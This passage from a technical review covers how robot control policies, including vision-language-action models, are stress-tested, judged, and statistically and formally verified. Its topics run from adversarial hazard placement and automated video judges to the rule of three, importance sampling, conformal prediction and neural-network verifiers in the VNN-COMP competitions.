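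Such a boundary is more useful to an operator than a list of failures because it can be used to set a limit on what the robot may lift. But these runs tested a conventional scripted program, not a learned policy, and the benefit of the extra sampling is uncertain. Kim's model's score for ranking failures above successes rose from 0.754 to 0.780, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kim reports 0.754 for both 10,000 and 20,000 evenly spread runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling near the boundary.

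### Harm while the robot completes its task

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure harm separately from task success. They add one hazardous object to an ordinary LIBERO scene, keep the instruction unchanged, and check that the robot can still do the task safely. They choose where to put the object by recording where the arm moves and grips in the original scene. If the policy doesn't cause the intended harm, they shift the object about 1 cm towards the point where the arm came closest to it or closed its gripper nearby, and try again. They make at most ten such shifts.

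The harms are damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to its surroundings. Some rules are broken in a single moment, while others are broken only by repeated contact or by two events in a particular order. Zhang and colleagues tested six policies, with ten attempts at each scenario. The share of attempts that ended in the intended harm ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5.

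Many of these attempts would count as successes on an ordinary benchmark. In one group of scenarios, π0.5 completed the task in 85.1% of attempts and caused harm in 96.3%, so it did both in at least 81%.

More capable policies were often more dangerous in these tests. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds at 97.1% of the original tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, but it caused harm in 90.5% of attempts, compared with 64.9% for OpenVLA. One likely reason is that a policy has to do part of the task correctly to reach a hazard placed along the way. An assessor who sees fewer collisions from a weak policy should check whether the arm got near the obstacle.

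These percentages are not accident rates either, because the hazards lay where the arm was likely to meet them. But the final adjustments explain only part of the result, since single attempts before any adjustment already caused the intended harm in 38.7% to 57.0% of cases, depending on the policy.

Kim's tests of learned policies also distinguish harm from task failure. Seven VLA entries, including two versions of GR00T N1.6, attempted 68 industrial scenarios in the Isaac Sim simulator. None completed any task, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank all seven equally. However, SmolVLA collided with something in 66 scenarios, while three of the other entries had no collisions.

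### Who decides that a run was unsafe?

Any test needs a way to decide whether the outcome was acceptable, which software testers call the oracle problem. In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every object and every contact between them, so it can check a rule such as "the arm never touches the glass". RedVLA uses checks of this kind. However, someone has to write a check for each harm, and a run that causes only harms without checks counts as safe. Tests on hardware have no exact record of every contact, so people usually have to watch the runs.

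In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tried to replace human judges with vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video. They showed GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half of them successes and half failures, and asked whether the robot had done its task. Each model judged the videos ten times. The table shows how often each model mistook a failure for a success or a success for a failure, calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

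| Task | GPT-4.1: failures accepted | GPT-4.1: successes rejected | Gemini: failures accepted | Gemini: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put an object in a container | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put an object on another | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

For a safety assessment, accepting a failed run is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. Gemini accepted more than half of the failures on two tasks. GPT-4.1 accepted few failures but rejected many good runs, which a person would then have to review. Typical errors were accepting a run in which the object almost reached its destination or the arm delivered the wrong can.

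The models' confidence did not help identify these mistakes. Gemini assigned its answers an average probability of at least 0.9999 on every task, including tasks where it was often wrong. An assessor therefore cannot rely on low confidence to pick out the cases a human should check.

When Saurabh and colleagues asked the models to grade the quality of successful runs, the models often overlooked slight collisions, unstable grips and brief losses of control, and gave too much weight to how the run ended. The researchers didn't ask about harm, but their results suggest that it would be harder to judge. A model that grades this way is likely to miss a robot bumping somebody halfway through a run that ends neatly.

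Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. An automatic judge costs about $0.03 and takes about seven seconds per video, which makes it attractive for large test campaigns. An assessor can test a judge before relying on it by giving it recordings with known harms and counting how many it accepts.

### Do failures found in simulation occur on hardware?

Zhang and colleagues built two physical set-ups with Franka arms, controlled by π0 and π0.5. The policies succeeded in over 90% of attempts on three tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, the robot picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. Real robots can therefore fail in the ways that the simulations suggested, at least when someone arranges the hazard.

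Zhao and colleagues tested whether training on simulated failures improves a real robot. They trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations for each of two tasks and ran it on a Kinova arm. Each policy had 20 trials per task. A trial succeeded if the gripper moved around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The original policy often moved to the same wrong place. After retraining on scenes from Q-DEG, it reached the correct bowl more consistently.

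Neither experiment measures how often simulation and hardware agree, because the reported results do not pair simulated scenes with the same scenes on a real table. To measure agreement, a tester would need to run a sample of scenes in both settings, including scenes where the simulated robot succeeded. Repeating only the simulated failures on hardware could reveal false alarms, but it would not reveal failures that occur only on hardware.

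A policy that succeeds in one simulator can fail completely in another. Kim trained GR00T N1.6 on data from the LIBERO benchmark, where it succeeded in 97.65% of attempts. The same network failed all 68 scenarios in Isaac Sim, including those with standard lighting, objects and positions. Kim attributes this to differences in rendering, physics and scene design, and concludes that a benchmark score does not predict readiness for industrial use.

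The result is strong evidence that a score may not carry over, but weaker evidence about why. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, so the tasks were possible, but the camera images and movement scaling may not have suited the learned policies. Kim suspects that a scaling mismatch caused SmolVLA's collisions, so some of the gap may come from how the policies were connected to the simulator. Kim plans 500 trials on a real Franka arm to test whether the friction and mass boundary holds there.

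Other testers use learned simulators. Zhao and colleagues cite one method that edits the robot's camera images with a generative model and another that uses Veo, a video model, to predict what the cameras would see as the robot moves. Such models can produce realistic lighting, surfaces and clutter that would take a long time to build by hand in a physics simulator. But a video model predicts only images, whereas a physics simulator computes contact from equations. If the predicted video shows a cup staying upright where a real one would fall, the tester records a safe run. The video also doesn't measure force, so someone has to judge from the pictures whether a contact was harmful, which brings back the oracle problem.

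### Does retraining on the failures help?

Zhao and colleagues retrained each policy to imitate its own shortest successful attempt in each difficult training scene. They also added 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting. The table compares success rates on scenes from Q-DEG before and after retraining. Its difficult scenes were held out of the training data.

| Policy | Original tasks: before | Original tasks: after | Difficult scenes: before | Difficult scenes: after |
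|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 89.6% | 54.8% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 93.8% | 47.2% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 95.6% | 38.0% | 81.8% |

π0.5 improved by almost 44 points on the difficult scenes, while π0-FAST barely improved. All three became worse at the original tasks. Zhao and colleagues call these drops minor, but they look larger as counts of failures. In 500 attempts at the original tasks, π0-FAST failed 16 times before retraining and 52 times afterwards. For π0.5 the number rose from 8 to 22.

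The choice of failures used for retraining also matters. Zhao and colleagues retrained π0-FAST on scenes from the search that only maximised the failure rate. Its success rate then fell from 27.9% to 24.8% on other scenes from that search, and from 54.8% to 36.9% on Q-DEG's scenes. They suggest that training on too narrow a range of failures makes a policy specialise in them, although here it did not help even with similar failures.

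All the difficult scenes came from searches against the original policies, so the results do not show how many failures a new search would find in a retrained policy, which may have different weak points. After each round of retraining, an assessor would need to run the search again and repeat the original tasks to check for lost skills.

Developers can also use recorded failures to train a separate guard that stops the robot. Zhang and colleagues built one that reads the internal activity of the policy π0 and estimates at each step whether harm is coming. On tasks included in its training, the guard reduced the share of hazardous scenes that ended in harm from 90.9% to 31.4%. Unnecessary stops and other interference lowered the policy's success rate in ordinary scenes by about 4 points. On two tasks excluded from training, the share of hazardous scenes ending in harm fell from 98.3% to 46.7%,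 and success in ordinary scenes fell by 10 points.

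## How many failure-free trials does a safety claim need?

Suppose a policy completes 100 ordinary trials without harming anything. Its true failure rate could still be 1%, because a policy with that rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. An assessor needs to know the highest failure rate at which such a record is still plausible.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails independently with probability p, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

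| Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

At 95% confidence, 100 trials without a failure support at most the claim that the failure rate is below 3%. A policy with a failure rate of 3% or more would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3%.

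A robot can also meet a safety target and still fail the test for it. With independent sensor errors, the braking robot collides in 4.5 of every 100,000 runs, which meets a target of below 1 in 10,000. Supporting that claim takes about 30,000 runs without a collision, but the robot has a 74% chance of colliding at least once in that many runs.

The same calculation works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. T hours without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/T on the failure rate. A claim of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a level familiar from machine-safety standards, therefore needs about 3 million failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and a thousand robots would take about four months. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million hours.

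Drug researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, and the same question applies to robot tests. In the tests by Saurabh and colleagues, the Gemini model detected only 46% of failures to pick up an object. If a judge with that detection rate finds no failures in 100 runs, the runs support only a claim that the failure rate is below 6.4%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups. If ten of 100 failure-free trials took place in dim light, the upper bound on the failure rate in dim light is 26%.

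### Importance sampling

Simulated runs are easier to do than real ones, but plain random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. The braking robot collides about once in 22,000 runs. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 collisions, or 2.2 million runs.

Importance sampling draws dangerous errors more often than they occur, then reduces the weight of each resulting collision to compensate. If the real sensor produces a set of errors x with density p(x) and the tester draws it with density q(x), a collision counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimated collision probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

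The most likely collision has errors just above 0, 0.15 and 0.30 m at the three readings, so the tester can centre the errors on those values, keeping the standard deviation at 0.1 m. Each error then exceeds its threshold half the time, and one run in eight ends in a collision. A run with errors of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 m is weighted as 0.00038 of a collision. The average weight of the colliding runs is about 0.00036, and an eighth of that is the original 4.5 in 100,000. This method reaches a standard error of 10% in about 2,400 runs, while plain sampling needs roughly 900 times as many.

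The gain depends on the choice of q. Drawing errors uniformly between −0.4 and +0.4 m would require more than 50,000 runs and give an estimate about 2% too low, because no run would include a larger error. A worse problem arises when the robot can also fail in a quite different way that q makes rare. A few thousand runs may then contain no example of that failure, in which case the estimate will look precise but be too low.

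Reweighting also can't correct a wrong p, such as one that treats related sensor errors as independent. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to importance sampling for self-driving cars, because real driving conditions are hard to model.

### Why an adversary's failures are not a failure rate

Importance sampling and adversarial search both concentrate on dangerous cases. With importance sampling, the tester can still estimate the failure rate, because they know the probability of drawing each case and can divide by it to correct for the oversampling. Adversarial search chooses each case based on earlier results, so the tester can't make this correction unless they record the probability of each choice.

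The search described earlier finds a collision of the braking robot in about 13 runs, but treating that as a rate of 1 in 13 would overstate the true collision rate by a factor of about 1,700. The rule of three doesn't apply to such searches either. If an adversarial search finds no failures in 1,000 runs, the tester can't conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%, because the runs were not independent draws from ordinary use and may all have tested similar, harmless conditions. The tester can still use the failures a search finds to choose q, then estimate the rate from new runs.

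### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. The tester sets thresholds of increasing danger and estimates the probability of crossing each one, given that the run has crossed the one before. The product of these probabilities is the failure probability.

For the braking robot, the first two steps are an error above 0 at the first reading (probability 0.5) and an error above 0.15 m at the second (0.067). The last step, an error above 0.30 m, has a probability of only 0.00135, so the tester splits it into three steps, with errors above 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m and probabilities of 0.159, 0.143 and 0.059. The five probabilities multiply to 4.5 in 100,000, and none of them is hard to estimate. With independent samples at each step, estimating the product with a standard error of 10% takes about 21,000 runs, many of which can resume from a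 saved state.

That is more runs than importance sampling needed, but the tester doesn't have to know in advance which errors cause the collision. The algorithm keeps the runs that crossed the latest threshold, copies them, and makes small random changes that preserve the correct probabilities. The copies resemble each other, so in practice the method needs more runs than this calculation suggests. Corso and colleagues say it handles more dimensions than importance-sampling methods that fit an explicit distribution, and cite its use on self-driving policies with many parameters. Like the searches, the method needs a score that rises gradually towards failure.

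### Few real trials, many simulated ones

Both methods estimate a rate in the simulator. To estimate the rate on hardware, Badithela and colleagues run some scenes in both settings and use the difference to correct the simulation. Their method, SureSim, applies a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference:

estimated real score = average simulated score over all scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

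If a policy averages 0.80 over 2,000 simulated scenes, but averages 0.06 lower on hardware than in simulation in the scenes run both ways, its estimated hardware score is 0.74. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid even for small samples.

The experiments used a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulations, the 90% interval for a policy trained to pick up a tomato narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Hardware trials alone would have needed over 25% more effort to match it, based on the estimated number of trials saved. For π0, with 60 paired trials and up to 2,100 additional simulations, the saving was over 20%.

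The saving depends on how well simulation predicts individual results. The correlation between paired scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π0. On an easier set of starting positions, π0's correlation was about −0.05 and the simulations brought no benefit. Adding more simulations stops helping beyond a certain point, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of paired trials. The proof also assumes that the paired and additional scenes come from the same distribution, but the additional objects in the experiment came from a separate online collection that the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones.

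The number of paired trials limits how rare a harm can be shown to be. Even if simulation and hardware agree on whether harm occurred in all 60 pairs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of scenes where they disagree. Without further assumptions, a million harmless simulations cannot bring the upper bound on the real robot's harm rate below 5%.

### Stopping early when comparing policies

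Testers are often tempted to keep running trials until the results look good. A policy that fails in 3% of trials has only a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without failure. But a team that runs ten batches of 100 has a 39% chance of getting at least one failure-free batch, which it could then report alone. Sequential tests let a tester check the results after every trial and stop early, while keeping the overall chance of a false conclusion below a chosen limit.

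*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test of whether one policy succeeds more often than another. The tester sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP calculates in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point. In one comparison, an early version of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each. Policies with closer success rates need far more trials. When the VLAs Octo and OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, STEP reached no decision. If those were the true rates, the tester would need to allow for about 500 trials of each.

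*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents N-SCORE, which also accepts scores between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The stake starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by 1 + ξ × (new score − old score), where the method sets ξ between 0 and 1 before the result is known. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop when the stake reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better, with a false-positive risk of at most 5%.

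Partial credit makes the bets more informative. Across five hardware tasks with a fixed budget of 500 trials, STEP needed 376 trials using only success or failure, while N-SCORE needed 286 using credit for completed steps. One task remained undecided under both methods. But credit for progress doesn't measure harm, so a safety assessor would need a different score, such as contact force scaled to between 0 and 1.

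*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to ranking many policies, using up to 50% fewer hardware trials than earlier methods that offer the same guarantee. Even so, 5,106 real trials of seven policies were not enough to separate the top five, whose average progress ranged from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Conformal prediction

Some testers want a guarantee about a failure detector rather than the policy it monitors. The detector scores each moment of a run and triggers a stop when the score crosses a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from recorded runs, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

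An alarm threshold can be set by recording the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and choosing the 95th lowest of these scores. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The probability that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

*FailureSpot* (2026) uses this idea to detect failures of VLAs, including π0 and OpenVLA. Its threshold changes during a run because scores vary even when nothing is wrong. It calibrates the threshold on successful runs of tasks the detector has already seen, so the guarantee limits false alarms on those tasks but not missed failures, which matter more for safety.

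To limit misses, a tester can calibrate the detector on failures instead. If the tester records 19 failures and sets the threshold just below the lowest of their peak scores, the detector has at most a 5% chance of missing the next failure, provided it comes from the same distribution. Reducing this to 1 in 1,000 takes 999 recorded failures, so conformal prediction still needs large samples. Its guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a detector on deliberately altered scenes to make it more robust to such changes, but this helps only to the extent that the alterations resemble what the robot later encounters.

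### When the assumptions fail

Trials with the same robot at the same table on the same afternoon are rarely independent. If a hundred failure-free trials take place in ten rooms and the outcome depends only on the room, they count as only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% instead of 3%. In the towel-folding comparison, the 50 trials of each policy consisted of five starting positions repeated ten times. The repeats measure chance variation at those positions but reveal little about other positions.

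Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. Suppose a legged robot falls in one of every hundred walks on a wet floor and never on a dry one. If 1% of floors are wet at the test site and 20% at the customer's, the robot will fall twenty times as often at the customer's site. A high average score can conceal such a weakness. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at the robot maker ANYbotics warn in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) that rare but consequential failures can persist in walking policies that do well on average.

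Finally, the controller has to stay the same. Retraining can make a policy worse at its original tasks, as it did with π0-FAST, so a failure-free record from before an update is weak evidence about the policy after it. A developer who updates a policy every month and wants 3 million failure-free hours for each version needs about 4,100 robots running without a break. To count hours from the old version, the developer has to argue that the update added no dangerous failures, and comparison tests can support that argument only for frequent failures. A conventional fixed-size test needs roughly 18,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has doubled the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000.

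## How is a property of a neural network proved?

A proof about a network has to cover every input in a stated set, whereas trials cover a limited number. Sometimes a computer can try every input. A single-precision distance reading between 0 and 1 m has about a billion possible values, few enough to test on a small network. Two such readings have about 10¹⁸ combinations, which is too many, and the TurtleBot3 policy takes 26 inputs. Verifiers therefore reason about whole ranges of inputs at once.

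The problem usually consists of a network, a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit, and a condition F(x) > 0, where F combines the network's outputs into one number. The verifier has to show that the condition holds for every input x in the box. Suppose the braking robot's network outputs one score for braking and one for driving on, and the robot follows the higher score. If F is the braking score minus the driving score, a proof that F > 0 for every reading from 0 to 1 m shows that the network always commands braking in that range. For an image classifier, the box usually contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and the condition is that the label stays the same, a property called local robustness.

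A verifier returns a proof or a counterexample (an input in the box with F(x) ≤ 0), or it runs out of time without an answer. It is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

A function with one neuron is enough to compare the methods: f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1. ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. So f is −0.5x + 0.1 to the left of zero and 0.5x + 0.1 to the right. Its lowest value is 0.1, at x = 0, so the property f(x) > 0 is true. A sketch shows this for one neuron, but a verifier must use a method that also works for thousands.

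### Why exact answers can be expensive

Once we know which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero), the network is a linear function, and finding its minimum is easy. The difficulty is the number of on/off patterns, which can be up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, for a network with 300 ReLUs. Within a small box of inputs, most ReLUs can't change state, so far fewer patterns are possible, and practical verifiers depend on this.

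Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A fast method for every ReLU network would therefore also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that turns one of these problems, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, into a network.

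Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding true or false values for its variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The example clause can become a neuron that computes ReLU(b − a − c), which is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Further neurons make a second output positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so a verifier that determines whether such an input exists also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

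This result concerns the worst case, and many useful properties are much easier to prove. It also reflects the fact that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm, for every network, that none exists.

### Solving constraints

A constraint solver searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can show that none exists. For f, it looks for numbers x and y that satisfy −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = ReLU(x) and y − 0.5x + 0.1 ≤ 0. All of these constraints except y = ReLU(x) are linear, and linear programming handles linear constraints efficiently.

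Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues published with their 2017 result, starts by ignoring the link between x and y, except that y can't be negative. It might then find x = 1 and y = 0, which give −0.4. But ReLU(1) is 1, so the solver tries to repair the mismatch. Raising y to 1 breaks the last inequality, and so does lowering x to 0. When repairs keep failing, the solver splits the problem into two cases:

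- If x ≤ 0, then y = 0, and the last inequality requires x ≥ 0.2.
- If x ≥ 0, then y = x, and the last inequality requires x ≤ −0.2.

Both cases are impossible, so f has no counterexample. Reluplex delays such splits because each one can double the work. Its successor, Marabou, also computes the range of each neuron's input, which often shows whether a ReLU is on or off without a split. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from solvers for logic puzzles. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records the reason as a new rule, which can exclude many other combinations.

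Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that general constraint solvers typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Li and colleagues work on a competing tool, but the competition results below are consistent with this claim.

### Propagating sets

Another family of methods passes the whole box through the network, layer by layer, and computes a set that contains every possible output. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number. For f, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so f lies between −0.4 and 1.6. These limits are correct, but −0.4 is too low to prove that f is positive. f could equal −0.4 only if ReLU(x) were 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and −0.5x were −0.5, which requires x = 1. Interval arithmetic can't rule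 out this combination because it doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x.

Zonotopes, a type of set that the tools CORA and PyRAT use, preserve this dependence. When x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so the method represents it as 0.5x plus an unknown amount between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.5x cancels the 0.5x term and leaves f between 0.1 and 0.6, which is the exact range. For ReLU(x) + 0.1, nothing cancels, and the same approximation gives a lower limit of −0.4, while interval arithmetic gives the correct 0.1.

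The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets, which describe a set by linear inequalities and can give exact results. For an exact result, the tool has to split the set in two at every ReLU that could be on or off, so the number of pieces can double with each split.

### Linear bounds, step by step

α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool in recent competitions, encloses the network between two linear functions of its inputs. It starts by replacing each ReLU with a lower and an upper line. These depend on the range of the ReLU's input z, from ℓ to u.

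| Range of the ReLU's input z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never below 0 | z | z |
| From ℓ below 0 to u above 0 | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ) |

The lines are exact in the first two cases, so the method loses precision only in the third. For f, the bounds are ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so the lower line is αx and the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5.

The tool then works backwards from the output to the input. At each ReLU it substitutes one of the two lines, and at each linear layer it multiplies out the weights. To find a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. In f the coefficient is +1, so

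f(x) ≥ αx − 0.5x + 0.1 = (α − 0.5)x + 0.1.

The last step is easy because a linear function takes its minimum over the box at a corner, where each input is at its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and at its upper limit if it is negative. For f this gives a lower bound of 0.1 − |α − 0.5|. A slope α of 0 or 1 gives −0.4, no better than interval arithmetic, but a slope of 0.5 gives 0.1, which proves the property.

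A large network has a separate slope for each undecided ReLU. The tool computes how the final bound changes with each slope, adjusts all the slopes to raise the bound, and repeats. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so a poor choice can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one.

In deeper networks, the lines for later ReLUs depend on the bounds for earlier layers. Consider g(x) = 0.7 − ReLU(f(x)), whose true minimum is also 0.1. If the tool knows only that f lies between −0.4 and 1.6, the upper line for the outer ReLU is 0.8f + 0.32. The backward pass then gives

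g(x) ≥ 0.38 − 0.8f(x) = 0.3 − 0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.4x ≥ −0.1,

where the last step uses the upper line for the inner ReLU. This is not enough for a proof. But if the tool first bounds f with its own backward pass, it learns that f lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The outer ReLU is then always on, and the bound on g rises to 0.1. α,β-CROWN can compute such intermediate bounds by running the backward pass separately for each neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation of training.

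### Splitting the problem

If the bound is still inconclusive, the tool splits the box, bounds each part separately and discards the parts it can prove, a method called branch-and-bound. When it splits f at zero, the ReLU is off in the left half and on in the right half, so the lines are exact and the bound is 0.1 in each half.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Interval arithmetic still gives −0.4 on the right half because it treats the two terms as unrelated. Using it to prove f requires halving the unproved parts until the original interval is divided into five pieces.

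The tool also needs a rule for choosing which input to split. One simple rule is to split the input with the widest range. Another is to multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and split the input with the largest product, since that input can change the bound most. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, although it doesn't always help.

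Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few of them. Halving each of the TurtleBot3 policy's 26 inputs would produce 67 million boxes. For such networks the tool can instead split a neuron's state into "on" and "off" cases. Each case constrains a value inside the network, which usually doesn't correspond to a smaller box of inputs. The β in the tool's name stands for the multipliers that bring these constraints into the bound. When f's ReLU is off, f(x) = −0.5x + 0.1 and x ≤ 0. Then βx ≤ 0 for any β ≥ 0, so f(x) ≥ (β − 0.5)x + 0.1. With β = 0.5, the lower bound for this case is 0.1 over the whole original interval.

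α,β-CROWN usually looks for a counterexample first, by following the gradient towards lower values of F from many starting points. If that fails, it tries a single round of bounds, and only then starts splitting. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The same procedure works for other functions with suitable linear bounds, such as sines and products, which is useful when the property also involves the equations of the robot.

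### ONNX and VNN-LIB

An assessor who wants to try several verifiers on one network needs file formats that all of them can read. ONNX is a widely used format that stores a network as a graph of operations together with its parameters. VNN-LIB is a format for describing the property to be proved in a separate text file.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. For f, it would require −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and f(x) ≤ 0. A tool reports "sat" if it finds a counterexample and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if it proves that none exists. This makes some mistakes easy to miss. If somebody swaps the limits and requires x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, the result is "unsat" for any network, because no such x exists. An assessor can detect this mistake by checking that at least one ordinary input satisfies the input limits.

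The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar or standard parser, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different files. It also couldn't express some useful properties, and benchmark designers worked around this by changing the networks. In one benchmark, the permitted output depended on the input, so its designers added connections that copied the inputs to the output layer.

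Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the mailing list vnn-list on 14 December 2025, has a formal grammar, typed variables and nonlinear operations. It also lets one property refer to several networks or several runs of the same network. An assessor could then require that a robot never brakes less when an obstacle is closer, which means comparing the network's outputs for two distances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 file, and that four benchmarks in the secondary track had no file in an older version.

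Commercial software supports these formats too. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the tool on ONNX networks from MATLAB R2026a.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Many of its organisers also develop verifiers, but they run all entries on rented cloud computers of similar cost and publish the result files. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scores 100.

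Seven tools competed in 2025, on 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in the secondary track. The smallest network had about 100 parameters and the largest 138 million. In 2026, 13 tools competed, on 24 main benchmarks containing 3,373 problems and six secondary ones containing 245. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. The table shows the main-track results of eight tools. The 2025 figures are those without a numerical tolerance. The last column counts wrong answers, including missing counterexamples.

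| Tool | Main method | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Solved 2026 | Wrong 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with splitting | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Several methods combined | | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Constraint solving with bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
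| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |

Marabou did not take part in either year. The scores aren't comparable between years because the benchmarks changed.

The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, give some idea of how much splitting adds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. Part of the gap may come from benchmarks it couldn't handle. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that it could handle, it proved 54 properties, while the three best tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The tools had about two minutes per property, whereas the original verification in 2017 took between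 seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

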